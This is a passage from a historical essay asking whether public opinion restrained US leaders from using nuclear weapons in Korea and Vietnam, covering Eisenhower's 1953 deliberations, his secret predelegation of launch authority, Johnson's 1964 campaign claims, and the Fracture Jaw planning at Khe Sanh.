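Voters were unhappy with the war itself. Gallup found that the share who thought it a mistake to defend South Korea rose from 20 percent in August 1950 to 49 percent in January 1951. Yet in September 1951, 65 percent thought the UN's military leaders were not tough enough in the truce talks. A president worried about the next election had reason both to end the war quickly and to avoid looking soft.

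Domestic politics may even have encouraged Truman to move atomic bombs closer to the war. In April 1951 he transferred nine of them to military custody and sent bombers to Guam, without telling the public about the bombs. Roger Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988) connects this with Truman's decision to dismiss MacArthur, who had publicly challenged the policy of limiting the war. Truman needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to support the dismissal, and moving the bombs helped assure them that he took the danger of a wider war seriously.

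### What Eisenhower proposed in 1953

Eisenhower became president in January 1953, after promising during the campaign to go to Korea and seek an end to the war. Under the orders he inherited, commanders could use atomic weapons only with the president's approval and only to avert a military disaster. They could use chemical, biological and radiological weapons only in retaliation. From February to May, Eisenhower repeatedly asked the National Security Council, his main forum for discussing strategy, to consider a wider use of atomic weapons. The State Department later published minutes of these meetings with some omissions.

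Eisenhower began discussing the use of atomic weapons on 11 February 1953, after the UN commander, General Mark Clark, warned that the enemy had packed the neutral zone around Kaesong with troops. According to the National Security Council (1953) minutes, he thought the area was a good target for tactical atomic weapons and suggested that allies who objected could supply three or more extra divisions instead. Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise to raise the subject with the allies yet, and Eisenhower ruled out discussing any weapons with them.

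At the same meeting, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles raised the moral problem. He said the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down this "false distinction".

On 31 March the National Security Council met with civilian consultants. Eisenhower admitted that Korea offered few good tactical targets, but said that atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and moved the front north to the narrow waist of the peninsula. One consultant, Deane Malott, wanted to use "a couple of atomic weapons". Eisenhower answered that perhaps they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious. The minutes record that he and Dulles agreed completely that "somehow or other the tabu" on atomic weapons had to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that they could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at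 the time.

By 6 May Eisenhower was asking about North Korean airfields as a target for the atomic bomb, and said his administration had to consider it "simply another weapon in our arsenal" (National Security Council). A week later he suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones against enemy dugouts, given the cost of shipping ammunition to the front. On 20 May the Joint Chiefs presented a plan to attack China and Manchuria as well as Korea, using atomic bombs. The council agreed to use the plan as a general guide if the truce talks failed and the United States had to do more in Korea (National Security Council).

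### The objections

Some generals doubted that the bomb would achieve much on the battlefield. Joseph Collins, the Army chief of staff, said in late March that the Communists were dug in along 150 miles of front, and that tests the week before had shown that well dug-in men could survive close to an explosion. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* also records his view that the Americans presented better targets for an atomic attack than the enemy did. He said that one bomb in the port of Pusan could seriously damage the American position, and that a landing fleet would be a perfect target. Bradley doubted that the airfields Eisenhower mentioned were worth an atomic bomb.

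The doubts about atomic weapons were weaker for targets outside Korea. General John Hull told the council on 13 May that Korea had no good strategic targets, but that atomic weapons would be highly advantageous in operations beyond it (National Security Council). The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to use them on a large scale or not at all, because a limited attack might fail.

Large-scale use of nuclear weapons in Korea would have depleted the stockpile that the United States also needed for a possible war with the Soviet Union. The National Security Council's *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), a staff study from early April, listed this among the military disadvantages. Nitze, still at the State Department, worried that an ineffective nuclear attack would make the remaining bombs less frightening.

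Attacking China also risked war with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower told the council on 20 May that his one great anxiety about the Joint Chiefs' plan was that the Soviet Union would attack Japan's almost defenceless cities from the air. A week earlier, Walter Bedell Smith, the under secretary of state, had warned that Soviet intervention was probable and general war a real possibility.

Eisenhower and the State Department spent more time on the allies than on any other political obstacle. Smith thought they might withdraw their troops from Korea and that NATO would probably break up temporarily, but that a quick victory would win most of them back. Eisenhower said that many Europeans considered a global war worse than surrendering to communism, because it would destroy European civilisation, and that the United States needed to keep them as allies. His solution on 20 May was to start quietly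 introducing the idea to the allies.

Asian opinion appears mainly in the staff study. Its drafters expected that expanding the war to China would alienate most of non-communist Asia, but also thought a substantial military success would improve America's position there.

### Where American voters come in

Counting references to the American public in the published minutes gives the following result.

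| Meeting in 1953 | What officials or consultants said about Americans | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Nothing | None |
| 31 March | They would welcome an armistice, but would support an all-out effort if the talks dragged on. Malott also mentioned "public hysteria" about atomic weapons | Towards force on the second point, unclear on the third |
| 8 April | They would never stand for calling off an armistice and going back to war | Against reopening the war |
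| 28 April | Nothing | None |
| 6 May | Nothing | None |
| 13 May | After their first relief at an armistice, they would bitterly criticise how little the war had achieved | Towards force |
| 20 May | Nothing | None |

The council discussed using atomic weapons in Korea at five of these seven meetings, all except those of 8 and 28 April. Nobody at those five meetings cited American voters' objections as a reason for holding back. Malott came closest with the remark about hysteria, which also concerned the danger of an atomic attack, but went on to recommend using the bomb.

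Eisenhower did think that voters limited what he could do. On 8 April he said that Americans would never accept a return to war after an armistice (National Security Council). That limited his ability to restart the war, not his choice of weapons. When Smith predicted on 13 May that people would complain about a meagre settlement, Eisenhower replied impatiently that the complainers could volunteer for the front line.

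Eisenhower's staff told him that Americans wanted to end the war on honourable terms but did not strongly demand any particular way of doing so. According to their study, most would probably support him if he acted vigorously, and most would probably also accept his explanation if he remained cautious. The study described vigorous action in general, so it may have underestimated opposition to the bomb. Still, his staff did not warn him that voters would punish him for using it.

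Some officials regarded public attitudes as an obstacle. *Candor And Korea* quotes a committee that urged the government to teach people that atomic weapons differed from others only in degree, and that expected to gain "greater freedom of action" if the public accepted this. In 1945 the Army had likewise proposed educating the public about gas. This is some evidence that officials felt constrained by the public, but it is much less specific than what Eisenhower and Dulles said about the allies.

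The armistice of 27 July 1953 removed the immediate occasion for using the bomb. Eisenhower had not rejected the Joint Chiefs of Staff's plan, and in December they again proposed using atomic weapons if the Communists resumed the war. He may never have reached the point of refusing, so it is hard to say what restrained him that year. Voters may have influenced the outcome indirectly, through selection, by electing a president who had promised to seek an end to the war. If so, they acted out of weariness with the war rather than horror of the bomb.

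### Rival explanations

Historians who emphasise military usefulness can cite the generals' own doubts and Operation Hudson Harbor, a series of rehearsals in autumn 1951 in which American bombers simulated atomic attacks in Korea. The rehearsals suggested that commanders would seldom find large bodies of enemy troops in time to hit them. Conrad Crane, a historian of American air power, stresses such practical difficulties.

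But the limited military usefulness of atomic weapons does not account well for American restraint in the spring of 1953, when the Joint Chiefs recommended them for a wider war. Nitze had also thought that they could work in Korea. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* argues that they could have substantially weakened enemy ground forces and destroyed China's capacity to make war. Limited usefulness better explains why the Americans did not drop a few bombs on the front line than why they did not attack Manchuria.

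Tannenwald considers the conversation of 31 March powerful evidence of an emerging taboo, because Eisenhower and Dulles complained in private about an inhibition they wanted to remove. However, they were describing other people's beliefs. Eisenhower compared the dollar cost of atomic and conventional weapons, so he does not seem to have shared the taboo, and it affected him in 1953 because breaking it would have been politically damaging. Tannenwald acknowledges that leaders began to use the word "taboo" when a tradition of non-use hardly existed. Truman, who was horrified by the killing of innocent people, fits the moral explanation better than Eisenhower does.

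T. V. Paul's explanation, that leaders feared for their country's reputation, fits Nitze's memorandum well. It fits less well with Smith's belief that a quick victory would repair most of the damage. If officials expected the allies to forgive them within months, concern for reputation was not much of a barrier by itself. The staff study treated precedent as a military problem, because American ports and airfields made better atomic targets than anything the enemy had.

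Matthew Jones's *After Hiroshima* (2010) emphasises race. American officials feared that using the bomb again in Asia would persuade Asians that Americans considered them expendable, and would help communists turn the region against the West. The State Department's warnings of November 1950 strongly support this emphasis. The National Security Council's minutes of 1953 support it less, because Eisenhower worried most about European opinion, and his concern about Japanese cities was that the Soviets might bomb them.

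Wittner is right that political concerns mattered even when some officials thought the bomb would work. But he understates how seriously American officials took Soviet retaliation when he says there was no prospect of a Soviet nuclear counterattack. Collins, Nitze and Eisenhower all raised the possibility of retaliation. Wittner's evidence on Korea concerns opinion abroad, so it cannot show that American peace groups or voters restrained Truman or Eisenhower.

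Fear of losing allies and fear of a wider war best explain the restraint in 1953. The two fears reinforced each other, since the allies objected largely because they thought a wider war would destroy them. The evidence about Truman is thinner, but his own revulsion and the diplomatic warnings each partly explain his restraint. Neither case clearly meets the definition of constraint by public opinion.

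### The conventional bombing

If American voters had been unwilling to let their government kill large numbers of Korean civilians, their opposition should have limited the conventional bombing too. According to the historian Bruce Cumings, the United States dropped 635,000 tons of bombs in Korea, compared with 503,000 tons in the whole Pacific theatre in the Second World War. It also dropped more than 32,000 tons of napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks to what it burns.

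The bombing began with some restraint. In the summer of 1950 General Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the heavy bombers, wanted to burn North Korea's main industrial cities. But Washington wanted to avoid unnecessary civilian casualties, which communist propagandists could exploit, and MacArthur refused to allow fire raids. The bombers attacked factories, railways and ports with high explosive, though many of these were inside cities.

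MacArthur abandoned this restraint when Chinese troops appeared. On 5 November 1950 he ordered the air force to destroy "every installation, factory, city, and village" between the front and the Chinese border, except for a few targets such as the hydroelectric plants. Within days bombers had burned much of the border city of Sinuiju. American voters and Congress had not demanded the change, and they did not stop it.

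Officials continued to say that they were bombing only military targets. Sahr Conway-Lanz, a historian of American attitudes to killing civilians, argues in *Collateral Damage* (2006) that this claim reflected a belief Americans still held, that attacking civilians deliberately was wrong. Officials did not challenge this belief, but the military widened its definition of a military target to include almost any building that could shelter soldiers or supplies, which in a Korean winter meant nearly every house. The military could then treat a town as a legitimate target and the deaths of its residents as an unintended result of attacking it.

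Americans had some chance to learn how extensive the destruction was. O'Donnell told a Senate hearing in June 1951 that almost the entire peninsula was "just a terrible mess" and that his bombers had run out of targets before the Chinese entered the war. His testimony did not cause an outcry that changed the bombing policy. Conventional bombers had already destroyed most of the strategic targets inside Korea, which helps explain why officials found so few for atomic bombs.

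In February 1951 George Barrett of the *New York Times* described a village whose inhabitants had died in the middle of their daily activities when napalm struck. Acheson evidently thought such reporting could do harm, but he wanted the censors to prevent it rather than the military to limit its use of napalm.

The Americans had spared the power stations on the Yalu River, which forms part of the border with China, and attacking them required Washington's specific approval. Truman gave it in June 1952, when the truce talks had stalled over the return of prisoners. Attacks on the large Suiho plant and other stations cut off most of North Korea's electricity for about two weeks. In Britain, Labour members of parliament protested and the government complained that nobody had consulted it, but some members of the American Congress asked why the air force had waited so long.

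In May 1953 the air force began attacking irrigation dams. It broke the Toksan dam north of Pyongyang on 13 May, the same day the National Security Council was discussing whether atomic weapons would upset the allies. The water swept away railway track, bridges and rice fields for miles downstream. Otto Weyland, who commanded the American air forces in the Far East, had been reluctant to attack the rice crop directly, and approved the raid as a way to cut the railways. The air force's journal later acknowledged that for the North Koreans, losing the dams chiefly meant losing their rice.

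The labelling of the dams as railway targets shows how the process Conway-Lanz describes weakened public constraint. Voters who opposed starving civilians could object to a raid on a railway only if they recognised that it might cause starvation. Everyone would have noticed an atomic explosion, and few would have mistaken it for an ordinary raid, whatever its target was called.

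## Eisenhower's secret advance permission to use nuclear weapons

During the Korean War, American commanders needed the president's approval before using an atomic weapon. From 1956, Eisenhower secretly gave a few senior officers advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without a new order from him, an arrangement historians call predelegation. Kennedy and Johnson kept it, and during the 1964 election campaign Johnson assured voters that the president alone controlled nuclear weapons. No commander ever acted on the permission, but an elected government had delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons without telling voters.

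### What Eisenhower authorised

Most of the evidence comes from top secret papers that the government released in the 1990s and later, many of them after appeals by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

Eisenhower first gave advance permission on 18 April 1956, for the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States and its territories. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, an analysis written for the White House in September 1958, describes how he extended this permission on 22 May 1957. The new authorisation also allowed the use of nuclear weapons in response to attacks on the United States by sea, in response to attacks by Soviet or Chinese forces on American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It would take effect only when the Defense Department had written detailed instructions,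 the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them, which he did in late 1959.

The main reason for the policy was that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut him off. A week before Eisenhower signed the 1957 authorisation, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised Secretary of State Dulles to accept giving the head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, advance authority to use nuclear weapons in case a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the same reason in their instructions to that commander, which the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces with many deletions. The other reason was that a commander who saw bombers approaching might have only minutes to shoot them down.

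Eisenhower worried that loose wording in the advance permission could start a war by mistake. The State Department's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* records that in September 1958 he spent about an hour and a half on a draft with Gordon Gray, his special assistant for national security. The draft gave a submarine trying to enter an American harbour secretly as an example of an attack that could justify nuclear weapons. Eisenhower emphatically rejected the example because the Navy had other ways of dealing with submarines. He also insisted that commanders have a means of confirming that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened, recalling Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had taken for news.

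That December Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray replied that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*. Eisenhower was uneasy but kept the provision. He mentioned the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident that should not set off a much larger response. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, points out that if Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

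The commanders who received this authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation if nobody could reach the president or a successor, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Commanders could act only when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision, and their authority lapsed as soon as they could communicate with the president again. They could respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on American forces abroad only if it threatened to destroy a major force.

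The clearest short summary of the permission is from 1964, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, described an updated version that was basically the same as Eisenhower's and distinguished four emergencies.

| Emergency | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What the commander could attack |
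|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that called for retaliation | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union, with a strategic attack |
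| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort that did not endanger the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where the explosions would kill the fewest civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a much less serious decision when they would hit only military forces.

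### Keeping the permission secret

At a meeting on 27 June 1958, Dulles warned that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else. Lay recorded that there would be only three copies of the amended draft, and that each commander would receive one sealed copy of his own instructions.

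The State Department's concern about allies led to a change in the text requiring commanders who defended American forces on foreign soil to respect agreements with the host government. But Eisenhower also had the department look for agreements that hampered American forces in defending themselves, and revise them where appropriate. He accepted a draft in which commanders no longer always needed the host country's consent, only whatever consent existing agreements required.

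There is little about American voters in these papers. The State Department had pointed out that presidential control was "of great political advantage at the present time." Dulles did not press the point, and Lay did not record whether the advantage was with voters or allies.

Eisenhower was more explicit that summer when he discussed custody of the largest weapons with John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. He said the military could respond tactically to an attack, but officers should not authorise great retaliatory strikes. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records two reasons: the danger that an officer might start a war, and "the concern our country might feel as to what military men could do."

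This is the best sign that public opinion influenced Eisenhower's thinking about delegation, but he still delegated the authority. The instructions he approved the next year let commanders order retaliation if a nuclear attack had cut them off from the president.

Gray's record of the long September discussion contains nothing about how voters might react to the instructions. Later in the same meeting, Gray mentioned domestic opinion as a possible obstacle to a wider war over the small islands that Taiwan held near the Chinese coast. The two men apparently did not think public opinion was relevant to instructions that voters were never supposed to see.

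Congress knew a little about the advance permission. Time reported during the 1964 campaign, in *The Fear & the Facts*, that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received written notice in 1957 of plans to let NATO's supreme commander use nuclear weapons in some emergencies, such as the president's incapacity.

### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and General Andrew Goodpaster briefed him on the contents of the president's emergency satchel. Goodpaster showed Kennedy a book in the satchel that contained the advance authorisations (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*).

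Bundy, who had just joined the White House, warned Kennedy that month that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you." Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in place, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows. They remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. General Lauris Norstad, then NATO's commander, later told a friend that he and the president had agreed in every crisis on what to do in an emergency.

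After the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve the updated instructions, and Johnson did so on the 26th.

Johnson made a substantial change only in October 1968. Until then, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which country was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. This was broader than Bundy's summary, which mentioned retaliation only against the Soviet Union. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing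 a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous."

Voters can hardly have caused that change, since they did not know about the plans and Johnson was not running for re-election. Burr connects the change with the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, which made a massive automatic response more likely to bring national destruction. The advisers kept the delegation but made it safer.

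### Goldwater and the question of whose finger

Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator from Arizona, made delegation a public issue. He suggested at a press conference in Hartford, Connecticut, in October 1963 that NATO "field commanders" should have more discretion to use tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield. He later claimed to have meant only NATO's supreme commander, an American general, but opponents had already focused on the plural "commanders". Nelson Rockefeller, a rival for the Republican nomination, asked during the New Hampshire primary how there could be sanity in such a proposal. Time reported that John Pastore, the keynote speaker at the Democratic convention, declared that only the president had the power to use the bomb.

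Goldwater made things worse by calling some battlefield weapons "small, conventional nuclear weapons" and comparing their power with that of ordinary arms. The smallest one in service, the Davy Crockett, had the force of at least 40 tons of TNT. In early September Johnson answered that no nuclear weapon was conventional and that using one was "a political decision of the highest order", according to The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1964).

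Richard Goodwin, a Johnson aide quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Daisy Petals and Mushroom Clouds*, recalled telling the campaign's advertising agency to make Goldwater's casual approach to nuclear weapons a major theme. On 7 September the campaign broadcast the most famous result, the "Daisy" advertisement. A small girl counts the petals of a flower until a man's voice begins a launch countdown, which ends in a nuclear explosion. The advertisement never mentioned Goldwater. The campaign paid to show it only once, but news programmes repeated it.

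In Seattle on 16 September, Johnson went beyond attacking Goldwater and said that the president alone was responsible for nuclear weapons and controlled their use "in all foreseeable circumstances" (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons*). He added that this had been so since 1945, under four presidents. He also described secret codes, electronic locks and a rule that two people had to act independently before anyone could fire a weapon.

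On 22 September Bundy told Johnson that the Seattle position was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception." He did not think it was enough to argue that instructions signed by a president are themselves a form of presidential control. He preferred a public statement that instructions already existed for "very specialized contingencies", and the next day he sent Johnson the summary of the four emergencies. On 24 September he reported by telephone that two generals, Earle Wheeler and Goodpaster, would see Eisenhower about the issue, according to the Miller Center's *Conversation with McGeorge Bundy, September 24, 1964* (1964). Johnson did not correct the record, although Eisenhower, a Republican, knew that the claim was wrong.

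Goldwater's main argument, which was also the reasoning behind Eisenhower's instructions, was that if communications failed, hours might pass before Washington heard of an attack. McNamara's Pentagon called this nonsense and boasted that any commander could reach the president within two minutes. But Time pointed out that when American destroyers near Vietnam fired at unidentified radar contacts that September, McNamara took 28 hours to tell reporters what had happened. In Indiana on 1 October, Goldwater argued that the Communists would attack Washington first, so the president and vice-president would probably not survive to give the order.

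Goldwater did not want NATO's commander to have to wait for a White House conference, whereas the existing instructions required a commander in Europe to try to reach the president first. But Goldwater's proposal covered only one commander and only tactical weapons, while the instructions Johnson had approved covered several commanders and, after a nuclear attack on the United States, strategic retaliation.

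### Did voters restrain anything?

Johnson won 61 percent of the vote to Goldwater's 39 percent. *Goldwater nominated for president*, a History Channel article, calls Goldwater's trigger-happy image a key factor in the defeat. If so, voters punished the candidate who openly advocated delegation, as politicians in both parties had expected. But the size of Johnson's victory does not measure opposition to predelegation, because Goldwater had also voted against the Civil Rights Act and alarmed people who depended on Social Security. Even voters who cared about nuclear weapons may have objected more to Goldwater's temperament than to giving commanders authority to use them.

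Public opinion affected what Johnson said but does not seem to have affected the instructions. He approved them in March 1964, after Rockefeller had attacked Goldwater over delegation in the New Hampshire primary. When Bundy saw a political problem in September, he gave Johnson two options for what to say in public, neither of which involved withdrawing the commanders' authority. Johnson may also have had security reasons for keeping quiet, but Bundy, who knew the details, thought a general statement was possible.

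Voters had some way of knowing that Eisenhower had delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. Time reported in September 1964 that he, Kennedy and Johnson had all done so. Stars and Stripes (1964) reported that in October a Republican task force stated publicly that Eisenhower had created a procedure for NATO commanders to use nuclear weapons if he could not give the order himself. One member of the task force, General Nathan Twining, had attended the December 1958 meeting on the instructions. But the president had told voters otherwise, and the documents that could have settled the matter were secret. Scholars began to publish evidence of the instructions only in the early 1980s. The first of the five conditions, that voters know of the decision, was therefore met only weakly.

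It is unclear whether voters objected to what the government was actually doing, because they had heard about field commanders starting a nuclear war, not about a general retaliating after the president had died. Bundy evidently thought Johnson could explain the real arrangement without political ruin, which suggests that Bundy expected people to tolerate it.

Eisenhower faced the voters in November 1956, a few months after he approved the air-defence permission, but they did not know about it. He approved the wider permission in his second term, when he could not run again. Voters could have punished Johnson in November 1964, and he saw the danger clearly enough to campaign on the issue. But secrecy allowed him to promise presidential control in public and leave the commanders' authority in place, so he did not have to choose between the voters and the generals.

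Voters also could not end predelegation by choosing between the candidates, because both accepted some form of it. They may still have chosen the candidate less likely to order a nuclear attack himself.

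## Nuclear options in Vietnam under Johnson and Nixon

By 1967 the United States kept about 3,200 nuclear weapons on land around the Pacific, and North Vietnam had none. The United States lost the Vietnam War, in which about 58,000 Americans died. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, considers the war one of the strongest tests of a nuclear taboo, because American leaders had strong incentives to look for a way out and many bridges, ports and airfields to attack. McGeorge Bundy later thought that nuclear attacks on such targets might have killed fewer people than the war the United States fought.

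The war is also a good test of whether public opinion restrains leaders. Richard Nixon secretly gave North Vietnam a deadline and threatened to attack. As the deadline approached in the autumn of 1969, Americans held some of the largest demonstrations of the war, and Nixon did not carry out the attack. Lyndon Johnson, his predecessor, faced less organised protest but was much more reluctant than Nixon to use nuclear weapons.

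### Johnson's advisers and the danger of war with China

Johnson's generals wanted nuclear weapons mainly for a war with China. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese advance. When Johnson consulted Eisenhower in February 1965, Eisenhower said he would use nuclear weapons if China intervened. He added that the "gentleman's agreement" against using them in Korea should not bind the United States again.

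Johnson's civilian advisers disagreed about nuclear weapons. At a meeting in November 1964, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he could not imagine a case for considering them, but Bundy thought political and military pressure might force the administration to do so. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had described that pressure in an October memorandum. He wrote that if Americans found themselves fighting Chinese troops, they would not again accept the frustration of holding back nuclear weapons, as they had in Korea. He expected voters to push for the bomb but also to resent the government that had put them in that position. His main objections to using nuclear weapons were that it would hurt America's standing abroad, especially in non-white countries, and that the Soviet Union might feel free to use them too.

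Johnson's senior advisers later testified that by 1964 he had decided against using nuclear weapons first, except perhaps to stop an overwhelming Soviet attack in Europe. He never asked them how much Americans would support using the bomb in Vietnam. If he had been tempted to use it and worried about how voters would react, he probably would have asked.

Harris polls before and after the Tet offensive of early 1968 found that about 25 percent of voters favoured using atomic ground weapons and 55 percent opposed it. According to Bundy, quoted by the History News Network, no president "could hope for understanding and support from his own countrymen" after using the bomb. But his judgment about the likely reaction does not show that Johnson refused because of public opinion. McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later said they had thought using nuclear weapons was morally wrong,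 and Bundy believed they would have resigned over it.

These recollections make the officials sound more resolute than they sometimes were. In April 1965 McNamara told reporters, on condition of anonymity, that inhibitions on using nuclear weapons were "NOT overwhelming". When the remark caused a stir in the newspapers, he said publicly that the military had no need for them in any foreseeable situation. Tannenwald thinks the first statement was a bluff aimed at Hanoi.

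### The JASON study

JASON was a group of about 40 scientists who spent each summer working on problems for the Pentagon. In the spring of 1966 one of them heard a senior official say it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to ..." to keep the other side guessing. The remark appalled Robert Gomer and the physicists Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, all JASON members. The four got permission to study whether tactical nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam, and wrote a secret 55-page report that set moral questions aside.

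| Use of nuclear weapons | What the JASON scientists concluded |
|---|---|
| Airfields, bridges and missile sites | Good targets. Nuclear bombing could quickly close North Vietnam's ten remaining airfields |
| Troops | Effective only against large concentrations. The enemy moved in small groups under forest cover, and canisters of small conventional bombs were more cost-effective against troops in the open |
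| Guerrilla bases in the South | Effective, but only with many weapons and with ground patrols to find the bases accurately |
| Supply routes such as the Ho Chi Minh Trail | Would take about 3,000 weapons a year. The enemy could clear fallen trees fairly easily |
| Fallout to make trails impassable | Would need repeating, and would endanger civilians up to 200 miles away |

The scientists concluded that nuclear weapons would be helpful but not decisive in South Vietnam, about as useful as a large increase in B-52 bombing. They also warned that American ports and bases were much better nuclear targets than the guerrillas, so the United States would be worse off than before if the Soviet Union or China gave the guerrillas nuclear weapons. Tannenwald considers such a transfer unlikely because the Soviet Union tightly controlled its nuclear weapons. The finding that there were few good targets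 for American nuclear weapons does not depend on whether a transfer was likely.

The scientists added a short section on politics, predicting that using nuclear weapons would severely divide American opinion no matter how carefully the government prepared the public. They wrote more about proliferation, the loss of allies and the possibility of general war.

Weinberg later explained that his own objections were ethical and political, but that he also expected there to be a good military case against using nuclear weapons. The four wrote in what Dyson called a "hard-boiled" style because they thought the Pentagon would find it more persuasive. Their report shows how archives can be hard to interpret, since people with moral objections may write down only military ones, even though the military analysis may still be right.

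Nobody knows whether the report changed any minds. Seymour Deitchman, whose institute supported the JASON scientists, thought McNamara had probably been briefed on it, and noticed that talk of nuclear weapons in the Pentagon had stopped by that autumn. McNamara did not remember the study and said he had not needed persuading.

### Fracture Jaw

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded about 6,000 American Marines at Khe Sanh, near the border between North and South Vietnam. Johnson feared another Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 siege that ended France's war in Vietnam. On 31 January Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide at the White House, suggested to General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the question of tactical nuclear weapons would come up if the Marines' situation became desperate. Wheeler asked the commanders for their views. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who led American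 forces in the Pacific, replied that a group in Okinawa was already working on a plan, codenamed Fracture Jaw.

*How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) uses Johnson's files to reconstruct what followed. Johnson seems to have first heard about the issue on 2 February, when Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, urged him to tell Wheeler that it was Wheeler's duty to keep the Joint Chiefs from raising it. Wheeler then forwarded an assessment from General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam. Westmoreland did not think he needed nuclear weapons yet, but he thought that they or chemical agents would be "active candidates for employment" if the situation changed dramatically.

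The next day Rostow wrote to Johnson and took the blame for letting the discussion start, which suggests that Johnson was displeased. The officers in the Pacific kept working on their plan anyway. On 7 February Sharp judged it sound and asked Westmoreland to send his part.

Then rumours reached the press. Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview broadcast on 9 February that he knew of demands for tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The same day Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Rusk about a team of nuclear specialists who had gone to South Vietnam. The specialists were in fact working on an electronic barrier against infiltration.

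On 10 February Johnson asked his advisers whether there were in fact no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and whether they expected "any more trouble on the nuclear matter". An aide later recalled that Johnson was extraordinarily upset to learn how far the planning had gone. Wheeler told Sharp not to send any plans to Washington. On 12 February Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop all work on Fracture Jaw and make sure nobody disclosed it.

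Milonopoulos concludes that the publicity triggered the order. The public therefore had some influence, in an election year, through a rival candidate and a hostile committee chairman. But although the publicity ended the officers' planning, Johnson had shown a week earlier that he opposed using the weapons. The main effect of the publicity was that he learned what his commanders were doing.

Johnson never had to choose between losing the Marines at Khe Sanh and using nuclear weapons, because the Marines held out. Rostow had proposed offering Westmoreland another division so that he would have no reason to ask for nuclear weapons, and B-52s eventually dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives around the base. Wheeler told senators that he did not expect to need nuclear weapons there, but that the Joint Chiefs would recommend them if he was wrong.

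Westmoreland continued to resent the decision. Few civilians lived near Khe Sanh, and he wrote in his memoirs that failing to consider nuclear weapons had been a mistake. His complaint supports the view that political and moral objections, rather than a lack of military interest, ended the planning, but it does not show whose objections mattered most.

### Nixon's ultimatum and the Duck Hook plans

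Nixon became president in January 1969 believing that Eisenhower's nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. He had told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was capable of anything, a strategy he called the madman theory.

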